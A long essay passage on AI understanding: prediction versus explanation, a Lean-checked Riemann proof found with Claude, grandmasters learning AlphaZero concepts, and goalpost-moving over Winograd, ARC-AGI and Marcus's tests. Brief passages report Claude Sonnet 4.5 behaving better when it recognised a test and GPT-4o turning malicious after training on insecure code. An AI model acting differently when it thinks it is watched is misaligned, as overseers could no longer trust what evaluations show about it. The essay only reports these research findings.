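The list is modelled on the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Beisbart keeps the conditions broad so that the result won't depend on any one theory of explanation.

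We can write the network's prediction as an argument:

the weather at noon was *x*

the weather at six is *f*(the weather at noon)

so the weather at six is *f*(*x*)

Here *f* is whatever function training produced. It may contain the physics of rising moist air, or it may be a set of correlations. The scientist doesn't know which, so she has no explanation she could accept or work with. At best, she has reason to believe that the network contains one. In Beisbart's comparison, you can be right that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is yourself.

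A conventional weather simulation may be just as hard to follow in detail, but its programmers wrote the Navier–Stokes equations into it, so people know it contains laws of fluid flow. Beisbart therefore blames the lack of a description of what the network does in terms of the weather, not opacity in general. Sullivan's kind of evidence may not supply that description, since a scientist could have excellent evidence that *f* tracks the right correlations and still not know whether it contains an explanation.

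Few uses of networks come close to meeting all five conditions. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a formula that matched its internal calculations and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. They could state and use this explanation. But Beisbart describes the case as "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network.

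Other uses provide understanding only in the weaker sense. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a climate model based on machine learning with and without the human influence on the atmosphere's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence, which suggests that it is a partial cause. Their model wasn't a neural network, but researchers could do the same with one. Cosmologists have run a network many times to learn which basic properties of the universe would produce the distribution of matter we observe. This method can mislead if the changed input usually occurs alongside another cause that the model omits. To rule that out, scientists must already know a good deal about the right explanation.

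AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also fits the weaker sense of understanding. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) cites biologists who point out that AlphaFold has learned the results of folding rather than the process. AlphaFold can correctly predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain has that shape only when it is joined to other chains and holds its iron-containing group. A biologist can use the predicted shape to explain what a protein does, but needs other research to explain why it folds that way.

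Beisbart's distinction also applies to the mole example. The network identifies which mole to worry about, but the doctor draws on dermatology to explain why the patient needs a biopsy.

### Reading a movement from the brain

Some philosophers fear that science has to give up understanding to get better predictions. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues this for parts of neuroscience. One of her cases is decoders, programs that read a person's intended movements from the motor cortex, for instance to control a robotic arm. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta 2018) compares a simple decoder from 1986 with later neural networks.

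The simple decoder assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and that its firing falls off with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the movement. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and the person wants to move 30° above the rightward direction. Relative to their average, the neurons fire at

right: cos 30° = 0.87

up: cos 60° = 0.5

left: cos 150° = −0.87

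down: cos 120° = −0.5

Each neuron's direction is multiplied by this weight, and a negative weight on left counts as a positive weight on right. The results add up to about 1.73 to the right and 1 upwards, which gives the expected angle of 30°.

If we add two more neurons that prefer right, the total becomes 3.46 to the right and 1 upwards, and the decoder gives 16°. We could have predicted without arithmetic that the answer would lean to the right. The philosopher Henk de Regt counts a theory as intelligible if a scientist can recognise its typical consequences without calculating exactly. The decoder passes this test even though it is wrong about the brain. It assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly, which they aren't, and neuroscientists no longer believe the cosine rule either.

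Networks decode movements more accurately but fail de Regt's test. Chirimuuta thinks they would fail it even if someone wrote out all their equations, because these would have too many terms that interact in complicated ways. She concludes that neuroscientists who choose the more accurate models understand less of the brain through them.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that a more accurate model may be harder to understand. But they deny that using one must leave scientists understanding less about the brain, which scientists study through many models and experiments at once. A complicated model can add to what scientists know if somebody interprets it. Crook and Kästner distinguish two obstacles to understanding a model. The first is that training produces a network without an explanation of how it works, though interpretability research might supply one. The second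 is that the explanation may be complicated, and Chirimuuta's argument depends mainly on this second obstacle.

Researchers studying hearing found that a network trained to classify natural sounds predicted brain activity better than their best hand-built model, which described sounds by their frequencies and timing. Critics call this "replacing one black box with another", because scientists then understand neither the brain nor the network. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, replies that a model can become intelligible as researchers develop better tools, and that the truth about the brain may not be simple. But Thompson also reports de Regt's view that scientists must be able to use a theory before they can understand anything through it.

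Crook and Kästner are right that there is no general trade-off between prediction and understanding, because a network that nobody can interpret today may teach neuroscientists something once they can. Until then, as Chirimuuta argues, an individual scientist can predict more with the network but reason better with the simple decoder.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether strong evidence is enough for understanding. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2 (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This gives the best possible limit on how far the number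 of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean instead of an ordinary paper. That is probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Mathematicians know that the theorem is true. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, that it proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept every step. The last check matters because AI models had helped people find bugs in such checkers earlier in the year. Breitner had just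 created one of the checkers, which comes with its own formal proof that it works (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

No human has read the code through, as McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work. Alpöge put the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary.

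A person could follow every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem holds. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A student can check an algebraic proof of this line by line and still find the result mysterious. She may see the reason only when someone draws a square of dots and shows her that each odd number is the number of dots in the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next.

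Nobody has found an equivalent of this picture for the Riemann hypothesis. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician whose four questions about Lean proofs guided the checks, said, "We don't even know why the theorem is true". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects similar reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to distil the ideas.

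The mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to care less about being first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. In a 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, he argued that people who look for a proof by hand also gain insight from failed attempts and from comparing their ideas with earlier work. People who receive only the finished text miss much of this insight.

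De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that mathematicians should be able to grasp and share a proof, so that they don't have to believe a theorem on somebody else's word. The Lean proof partly meets this standard, since anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checks, though they have to trust the software. "Empty" is too strong, because mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption.

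The fact that a machine found the Riemann proof does not by itself stop mathematicians from understanding it. In August 2026 Claude produced a smaller result about the zeta function, and Anthropic reported that Alpöge and Ralph Furman worked through it to understand how it related to earlier research. There is also some reason to expect progress on the larger proof. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador isn't a mathematician, but if this is right, the experts already know the individual tools and have to work out how they fit together.

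By Beisbart's conditions, mathematicians are like the person who trusts Berta. They have excellent reason to accept the proof, which may contain an explanation, but they can't yet state that explanation or apply it to a similar problem. This is a problem for anyone who thinks strong evidence is enough for understanding. It isn't directly a problem for Sullivan, who left mathematics for future work and thought it might need a different kind of link.

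### Teaching world champions

Researchers have tested whether people can learn ideas from a system that outperforms them. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

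To find a concept, the researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with a worse one that it had considered. They looked for a direction **v** in the network's internal state such that

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at each move, where **z**⁺ is the state along the preferred line and **z**⁻ the state along the worse one. Such a direction may stand for something that the better line achieves. They then tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they dropped another 27.1% that AlphaZero's games did not represent better than human games did.

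Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any label or explanation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
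| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the opponent's king. That weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, though players usually value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

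Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice or from an easier second set. The lesson may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think this is less likely with champions, who look for such moves anyway.

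It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. Beisbart allows that a person who learns to anticipate a network's answers grasps some connections in the network's subject matter, but he wouldn't call this explanatory understanding unless she also had the explanation. The grandmasters had part of an explanation. For example, one said that a quiet queen move, which he called "not natural", stopped an enemy knight from advancing and prepared a pawn break. But the researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a single concept had in common.

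Other networks may be harder to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of a different chess network encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. But Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero, so people can apparently learn some ideas that don't match the ones they already had.

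## Changing the definition after a counterexample

Before 1997 many people thought a computer would have to think to beat the world chess champion. After Deep Blue did it, chess mattered much less in arguments about machine intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that whenever a machine gains an ability that had seemed uniquely human, people call it merely mechanical and change what counts as "real intelligence". This is known as the AI effect. GPT-4.5 received little news coverage when it passed a Turing test in 2025.

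Changing a definition after a counterexample doesn't prove that anybody reasoned badly. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, and until IBM built it, nobody could be sure this would be enough to beat the world champion. People who had treated good chess as a sign of thought learned it was a poor sign. But someone determined never to credit a machine with thought would have changed their mind about chess in the same way.

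### The picture frame

Mathematicians once had a similar argument about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retold it as a conversation between a teacher and some pupils. They begin with a conjecture of Leonhard Euler's, that every polyhedron satisfies

V − E + F = 2

where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

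Then a pupil called Alpha brings up a picture frame. A frame with a rectangular opening and diagonal joints where its sides meet has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 is 0.

Another pupil, Delta, answers that a picture frame is not a genuine polyhedron. He has already rewritten the definition several times to exclude other counterexamples. Alpha sarcastically suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as a solid for which the formula holds, since then there would be nothing left to investigate. Real mathematicians came close to doing this. Lakatos quotes Ludwig Schläfli, who in 1852 refused to count a certain star-shaped solid as genuine because it didn't satisfy the formula.

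The philosopher Antony Flew gave this move its popular name, "no true Scotsman", in 1975. In his example, a Scotsman reads about a crime in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads that a man from Aberdeen has done something worse, and says that no *true* Scotsman would do it. His claim can no longer be false, because he will use the crime itself as proof that the man isn't a true Scotsman.

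In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the teacher instead goes back to the proof of the conjecture. Its first step is to imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cut out one face, and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. This works for a cube but not for the picture frame, because the frame has an opening in the middle. So the proof had relied on a condition that nobody had noticed, that the solid can be stretched flat in this way. The teacher adds this condition to the theorem, which now covers only solids that would inflate into a ball and so excludes the frame, which would inflate into a ring.

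The teacher has excluded the frame, as Delta did, but his condition also applies to solids that nobody in the class has counted. A frame with two openings won't stretch flat either, and if its faces have no holes, its total is −2. With Alpha's sarcastic definition, we would have to count its corners, edges and faces before we knew whether it was a polyhedron. The teacher's condition can also be insufficient. Alpha puts a small cube in the middle of the top of a larger one. The result would inflate into a ball, yet its total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, so the class has to add that no face may have a hole in it. According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), the search did find something worth naming, the polyhedra that are equivalent to a sphere.

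### Four tests of a new condition

Suppose a critic says that a machine would understand English if it passed a certain test. A machine then passes, and she says that understanding requires something more. The polyhedra example provides three ways to judge her new condition, and the comparison with people provides a fourth.

If someone stated the condition before the result, nobody can have invented it to explain the result away. A condition stated afterwards may still be a good one. The teacher found his only after he had seen the frame, but the proof already relied on it.

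One test of a new condition is whether there is a reason for it apart from the counterexample. The proof needs a solid that can be stretched flat, so there would be a reason for that condition even if no one had raised the picture frame as a counterexample. But the Scotsman's only reason for denying that the man from Aberdeen is a Scotsman is that the man committed the crime.

Someone who says that people understand and machines don't has to hold both to the same definition, so a condition is too strict if it would rule out most of the people we credit with understanding. She may still ask for more evidence from a machine, since an LLM may misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't.

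One test of a changed definition is whether it predicts new failures. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when it is fair to move the goalposts for AI, takes this test from Lakatos's later work on science. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Followers of Ptolemy had protected their theory by adding small circles to the planets' orbits, which fitted the motions already recorded but failed to predict new ones.

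A condition can pass some of these tests and fail others. Searle stated his requirement in 1980, long before LLMs, gave reasons for it that didn't depend on any program's results, and thought that human brains met it. So he can't be accused of changing it to exclude a successful program. But his requirement doesn't predict that any program will fail, because he allowed that a program could give perfect answers and understand nothing. Bender and Koller used their octopus thought experiment to make testable predictions, and one of these, about simple sums, soon proved wrong. Block also changed a definition, but he did it to strengthen the view he was about to attack rather than to protect his own.

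### The trophy and the suitcase

In his 1972 thesis, *Understanding Natural Language*, Terry Winograd discussed a sentence about city councilmen who refused some demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its most famous sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A program has to identify what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

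Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* why this seemed to require understanding. Readers use their knowledge that one thing won't fit inside another if the first is too big or the second too small, and it was natural to suppose a program would need the same knowledge. The design also blocked the obvious shortcuts. Since the twins differ by only a word or two, a program that always picks the nearest noun will get one right and the other wrong. Levesque excluded pairs in which only one answer makes sense, such as one that asks whether the women or the pills were pregnant, and pairs that a program could solve from words that often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast". Guessing would score 50%, while people score about 95%.

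In 2011 a researcher told one of the test's creators that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, but for years the test seemed very hard. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and others scored 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences with a language model, and in November another team reached 90.1%.

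Two of those creators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, were among Kocijan's co-authors in 2022. They concluded that solving the sentences does not amount to having common sense, let alone intelligence. They thought they had been wrong to assume a machine must solve a problem the way people do. Their sentences also covered too few kinds of knowledge, with almost nothing about what one person believes about another's beliefs. And they had chosen a test that was easy to mark over one that would settle the question.

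They had some evidence for this. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the reader has to decide whether the owner will get the tree or the roof "repaired". But this shortcut can't explain most of the success. A program that used it for those 37 sentences and guessed the rest would score about

13.6% + ½ × 86.4% = 56.8%

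Stricter marking, which requires a program to get both sentences in a pair right, makes more difference. If a program gets 90% of the sentences right and each mistake falls in a different pair, it gets only 80% of the pairs right. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues tightened the marking and corrected for flaws in the sentences and the training, the scores of existing language models fell significantly.

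Others had stated the extra condition years before the result, so it would be unfair to call this conclusion an excuse. Hofstadter had warned Davis in an email in February 2011 that engineers would beat the test with clever tricks "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". In 2013 Charles Ortiz was among those who suggested that programs should have to explain their choices, but the creators left this out because they saw no clear way to mark explanations. Most adults can also meet the condition, since they can say why a large trophy won't fit in a suitcase. The creators changed their view of the evidence rather than of what understanding is, since they had never thought that understanding consists in working out what pronouns refer to.

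Kocijan and colleagues also made a testable prediction that AI was more likely to fail conspicuously when discussing a pot that someone knocks off a counter than when discussing whether machines can be conscious. This was reasonable in 2022, but it poorly describes the best models of late 2026, which answer nearly all such everyday questions in plain text. Passing the old test is still weak evidence of understanding, but the failures that once supported the critics' case have mostly disappeared.

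### Easy for humans, hard for AI

In the Winograd challenge the test came first, and its creators worked out afterwards what it measured. In 2019 François Chollet started with a definition. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, then built a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to measure it. He was defining intelligence rather than understanding, but his work is an example of keeping a definition and changing the test.

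In the original puzzles, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The next version required solvers to combine several rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small games played on a grid, with no instructions or stated goal. Players have to work out what the controls do and how to win, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with human players.

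| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 5% in 2019 | about 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% in May 2025 | 91.25% in the 2026 competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | under 1% in March 2026 | 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one in November 2026 |

Each new version exposed a weakness that the previous one had missed. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's model o3, at a medium setting, scored 53% on the original puzzles and 3% on the new ones. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by December 2026, four teams in the foundation's yearly competition had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner a year earlier had scored 24%.

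The model that reached 100% on the games was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The effect can be large, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described in July with an earlier model. Astra has mastered these games if we count the stored reasoning as part of the system, but only most of them if we don't.

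*Summits and Goalposts* defends the foundation against the charge of moving the goalposts, because each version comes with an account of what machines still lack. The timing supports this defense, since in January 2026, before the games came out, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the abilities they would require. The designers also risked being wrong by predicting that even a machine that won the games would need many more actions than people. They were wrong on this point. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that an earlier version of Astra had used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of the levels.

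A more serious objection is about what the scores show. The foundation wants to measure the gap between current AI and a human level of general intelligence, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". The designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low score at launch shows that they found a weakness but not how far AI falls short overall. Astra's success hasn't persuaded them that it has general intelligence either. They said at launch that beating the games would not prove this, and their definition supports them, since it requires a system to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. But the claim that machines still fall short means something only if the designers could run out of tasks. If they can no longer find anything that people learn more efficiently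 than machines, they should say that the gap has closed.

ARC Prize's next step will be a good test of this. It is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself. About 500 members of the public set the human standard for the games, and few of them could probably do either of these things on request. If most people would also fail the new test, a machine's failure would not show that it falls short of the human level.

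### Six frogs on a log

In 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, published several prompts that they had failed. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2's completion put the new total at seventeen. In another, which he wrote with Davis, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's completion, the person drinks it and is now dead. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander showed that newer models handled many of the old prompts correctly. He expected larger models to fix the next set of failures too.

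Marcus replied that the prompts had always been samples from classes of problem that LLMs find hard, such as physical, biological and social reasoning and keeping track of objects and people. A model could learn that there are seven frogs and still fail on other questions of the same type.

This is a reasonable reply, because a single prompt is a poor test once it has been on the web for two years. It also predicts new failures, if other people can tell which questions belong to the class. An independent group could write a hundred new questions every year and record how many the best models get wrong. If the number fell from 60 to 3, Marcus could still say that the class of error persists, but only in the sense that it persists in people too. The closest test to this in 2026 is *Humanity's First Exam*, in which the best models made few mistakes, mostly about pictures. The claim about physical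 reasoning therefore still has some support for photographs, but very little for situations described in text.

Marcus has also held for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, in which explicit symbols stand for objects and rules. While playing the games, Astra wrote itself compact notes in a notation of its own, recording where things were and which controls moved them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" and the system impressive. He stated his condition long before the result and acknowledged that a machine had at least partly met it, which someone who was only protecting a conclusion would not do. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that he suspects there will be many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He would need to say which tasks and how many problems to make that prediction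 testable.

### A routine called UNDERSTAND

People also revise definitions to make them less demanding. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave the main loop of a program a name like UNDERSTAND. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his suggestion that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott thought the original name was most likely to mislead the programmer himself.

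Mitchell argues that researchers do the same when they name tests after the skills they hope to measure. One widely used set of language tasks is called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When models outscored people on such tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that Microsoft's AI had outperformed humans in "natural-language understanding". The headlines would have been just as accurate, but much less exciting, if they had used an arbitrary label such as "G0034" instead.

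The four tests work in this direction too, with small changes. The name came before the high scores, so nobody lowered the standard to fit a result. But apart from the name, there was little reason to think that doing well on these tasks amounted to understanding language. We can also ask whether we would say a person understood English if she could do only these tasks. Finally, a more lenient definition should predict new successes, instead of the new failures we expect from a stricter one. A model that understands language should do well on other reading tasks, yet BERT failed when researchers altered one of its tests.

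A company can also lower a standard after the fact. Mitchell mentions attempts to "redefine 'full self-driving' into existence" after several companies promised it for 2020.

### Claims that survive everything

The experts who build AI systems can be just as evasive about their own understanding. Guest and colleagues hold that developers understand neural networks despite being surprised by them, as physicists understand a double pendulum they can't forecast. The comparison gives a reason, independent of AI, for separating understanding from prediction, and people are held to the same standard in other fields. But physicists can also say what would show that they had misunderstood the pendulum, such as it swinging higher and higher with nobody pushing it.

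Developers who claim to understand a model should be able to name a result that would count against that claim. One candidate is the discovery that training GPT-4o on insecure code also led it to give malicious answers on other subjects. If the developers reply that understanding a network only ever meant knowing its design and its training goal, then no behaviour could count against their claim. In the same way, no solid could refute the formula V − E + F = 2 if only solids that satisfy it were called polyhedra.

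The claim that nobody understands AI models can be just as hard to refute. Researchers keep explaining parts of models, such as Llama's step from June to 14, but after each discovery someone can reply that nobody understands the *whole* model. This is true. But if "understand" means "understand fully", nobody understands a mouse or the French economy either, and the reply will stay true until somebody has explained every weight in the model.

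A sceptic can avoid changing her definition after a counterexample by saying in advance what would change her mind. Lillicrap and Kording did so in 2019, when they asked for a description good enough to let us write a working network without training it. They set this condition before most of the discoveries and had an independent reason for it, but we don't ask as much of experts in other fields. Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027 is easier to defend on this point, because doctors do something similar with patients. It also has a date, so we can check whether he met it.

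The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have lowered their aims, but they announced the change and didn't claim to have achieved their earlier aims. If they had found the direction for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and declared that they understood the model, McDermott's complaint would have applied to them.

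## Whether the disagreement is only about a word

McDermott's advice to rename a routine G0034 works for arguments as well as programs. If two people disagree about whether a model understands medicine, they can stop using the word "understand" and see what they still disagree about. The philosopher David Chalmers developed this idea into a general method in *Verbal Disputes*.

Some disputes disappear when people stop using the disputed word. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* insists that the whale is a fish, then explains that it differs from other fish in having lungs and warm blood. He and a zoologist could agree on every fact about whales and disagree only about whether "fish" should cover anything that looks and swims like one. But if two jurors disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer, they will probably still disagree about whether he held the knife after the judge bans the word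 "murderer".

The method has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a claim that the two people can state without it, still disagree about, and were disagreeing about all along.
3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there is none, it was about the word.

When each side has its own definition of a word, Chalmers replaces the word with numbered versions, one for each definition. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who argued about two programs that predict falls, could say that a program understands₁ falling bodies if it scores well on the test, and understands₂ them if it computes the distance from the time. They would then agree that LOOK-UP understands₁ falling bodies better and that only EQUATION understands₂ them. They might still want to know which of these is *real* understanding. Chalmers thinks that once they agree on everything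 else, this question is only about how people use a word, and that they would learn nothing more about the programs from the answer.

Consciousness is an exception to this method. Two people might agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, yet disagree about whether it is conscious. If they ban the word "conscious", they can only argue about whether the mouse "has experiences", which is the same question. Chalmers believes that the dispute is real but that they have no more basic words for stating it. Daniel Dennett held that once we know what a creature can do, any further question about its consciousness is empty. So the method can't settle an argument with someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, but it can show that the argument is about consciousness.

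People can also agree in words while meaning different things by "understand". Searle denies that a model trained only on text understands what it writes, and so do Bender and Koller. If the model were also trained on photographs, Bender and Koller's argument would no longer apply to it, but Searle would still deny that it understands.

Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on who is having it. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's miss some merely verbal disputes, so a dispute that continues after the word is banned may still not be worth having.

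### Four senses

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, takes a similar approach. Its author, writing in 2024 or earlier, suspected that people who argue about whether an LLM understands something have different claims in mind:

1. The weights contain a procedure or representation that fits the thing in question.
2. The weights contain a general ability to reason, strong enough to model many unrelated things, including this one.
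3. The model has this general ability and also distinguishes its picture of the world from the world itself.
4. The model has this general ability and can also work through a problem slowly and explicitly, as people do when quick answers aren't good enough.

The author thought it was obvious that models contain fitting representations, since researchers had found them for modular addition and Othello. The author also wouldn't have bet against models having a general ability to reason, but didn't think they could yet reason slowly and explicitly, or distinguish their picture of the world from the world itself.

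Once we separate the claims, each is about facts, and some of the facts have changed. Many models now reason slowly and explicitly, writing out long chains in which they plan, check their work and backtrack before they answer. It is harder to say whether they distinguish their picture of the world from the world itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised that a situation was a test, which suggests it kept some track of the difference between how a situation looked and what it was. A commenter on the post had argued that this ability comes in degrees and was already starting to appear.

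If the whole dispute had been about a word, no new model could have changed the answer. The title of the post is right about two people who mean different things by "understand" and would accept each other's claims once they heard them. But it is wrong if both mean a general ability to reason and disagree about how far it extends, because they then make different predictions about how a model will handle a problem unlike any in its training.

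### A broken rhyme and an unexplained network

Mancoridis and colleagues disagree with Queloz and Beckmann about whether GPT-4o had any real understanding of the ABAB rhyme scheme that it explained and then broke. Even if we stop using the word "understand", there is still a factual question about whether the network had the means to produce the rhyme and didn't use them, or lacked them.

This affects which repairs we should expect to work. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a model without the right circuitry needs more basic training on text. If it has the circuitry but doesn't use it properly, later training may be enough. If it had too little room to compute, it may only need to write more steps before it answers. Researchers could first try the repairs that need less training.

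The disagreement is partly a value judgement about how much a correct explanation should count. A teacher who wants a model to explain rhyme schemes might be happy with GPT-4o, but a publisher who wants sonnets would not be. The disagreement is also partly about what "understanding" means. Mancoridis and colleagues define it by correct use, so GPT-4o would not meet their definition regardless of what researchers found inside it.

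Guest and colleagues disagree with Alon Zakai about whether developers understand the networks they design. Without the word "understand", they would still disagree about whether networks contain anything more than correlations, a question researchers can investigate one network at a time. Zakai should also expect interpretability research that traces a network's procedure to help developers foresee failures they couldn't have foreseen from its design, whereas Guest and colleagues should expect it to add little.

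They may also disagree about values, because Guest and colleagues think that talk of mystery helps companies. One worry is that a company will refuse to answer for a system by saying that nobody understands it, but the law doesn't have to accept this excuse. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) cites a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The airline was responsible because it operated the chatbot, whether or not anyone there understood it.

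### The case for dropping the question

If we can say everything worth knowing without the word "understanding", perhaps we should keep it banned. Queloz and Beckmann call people "indifferentists" if they think that a model is good enough when it gives the outputs we want, and that asking whether it understands is idle speculation. They note that people practise this view more often than they defend it in print. The LessWrong post comes close to defending it, since it ends by saying that most arguments about LLM understanding probably aren't worth the time.

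Lin proposes asking instead what tasks a system can reliably perform and what kind of agency we are attributing to it without saying so. Lin accepts that current models have "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the human kind. Lin also wants evaluators to test the whole system as people use it, including its tools and instructions, because the same model can do well in one setup and badly in another.

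Two medical trials support this. In the first, from 2024, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with ordinary resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary resources. A later trial used the same cases and marking and, Lin remarks, the same model, but it changed how people worked with the AI. The doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and then the AI synthesized the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with ordinary resources.

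An indifferentist could say that a hospital learns more from these trials than from any argument about whether GPT-4 understands disease. But the doctors in the first trial gained almost nothing from having access to GPT-4, even though it diagnosed better than they did. One possible reason is that they couldn't tell when to trust it.

### What the doctor needs to know

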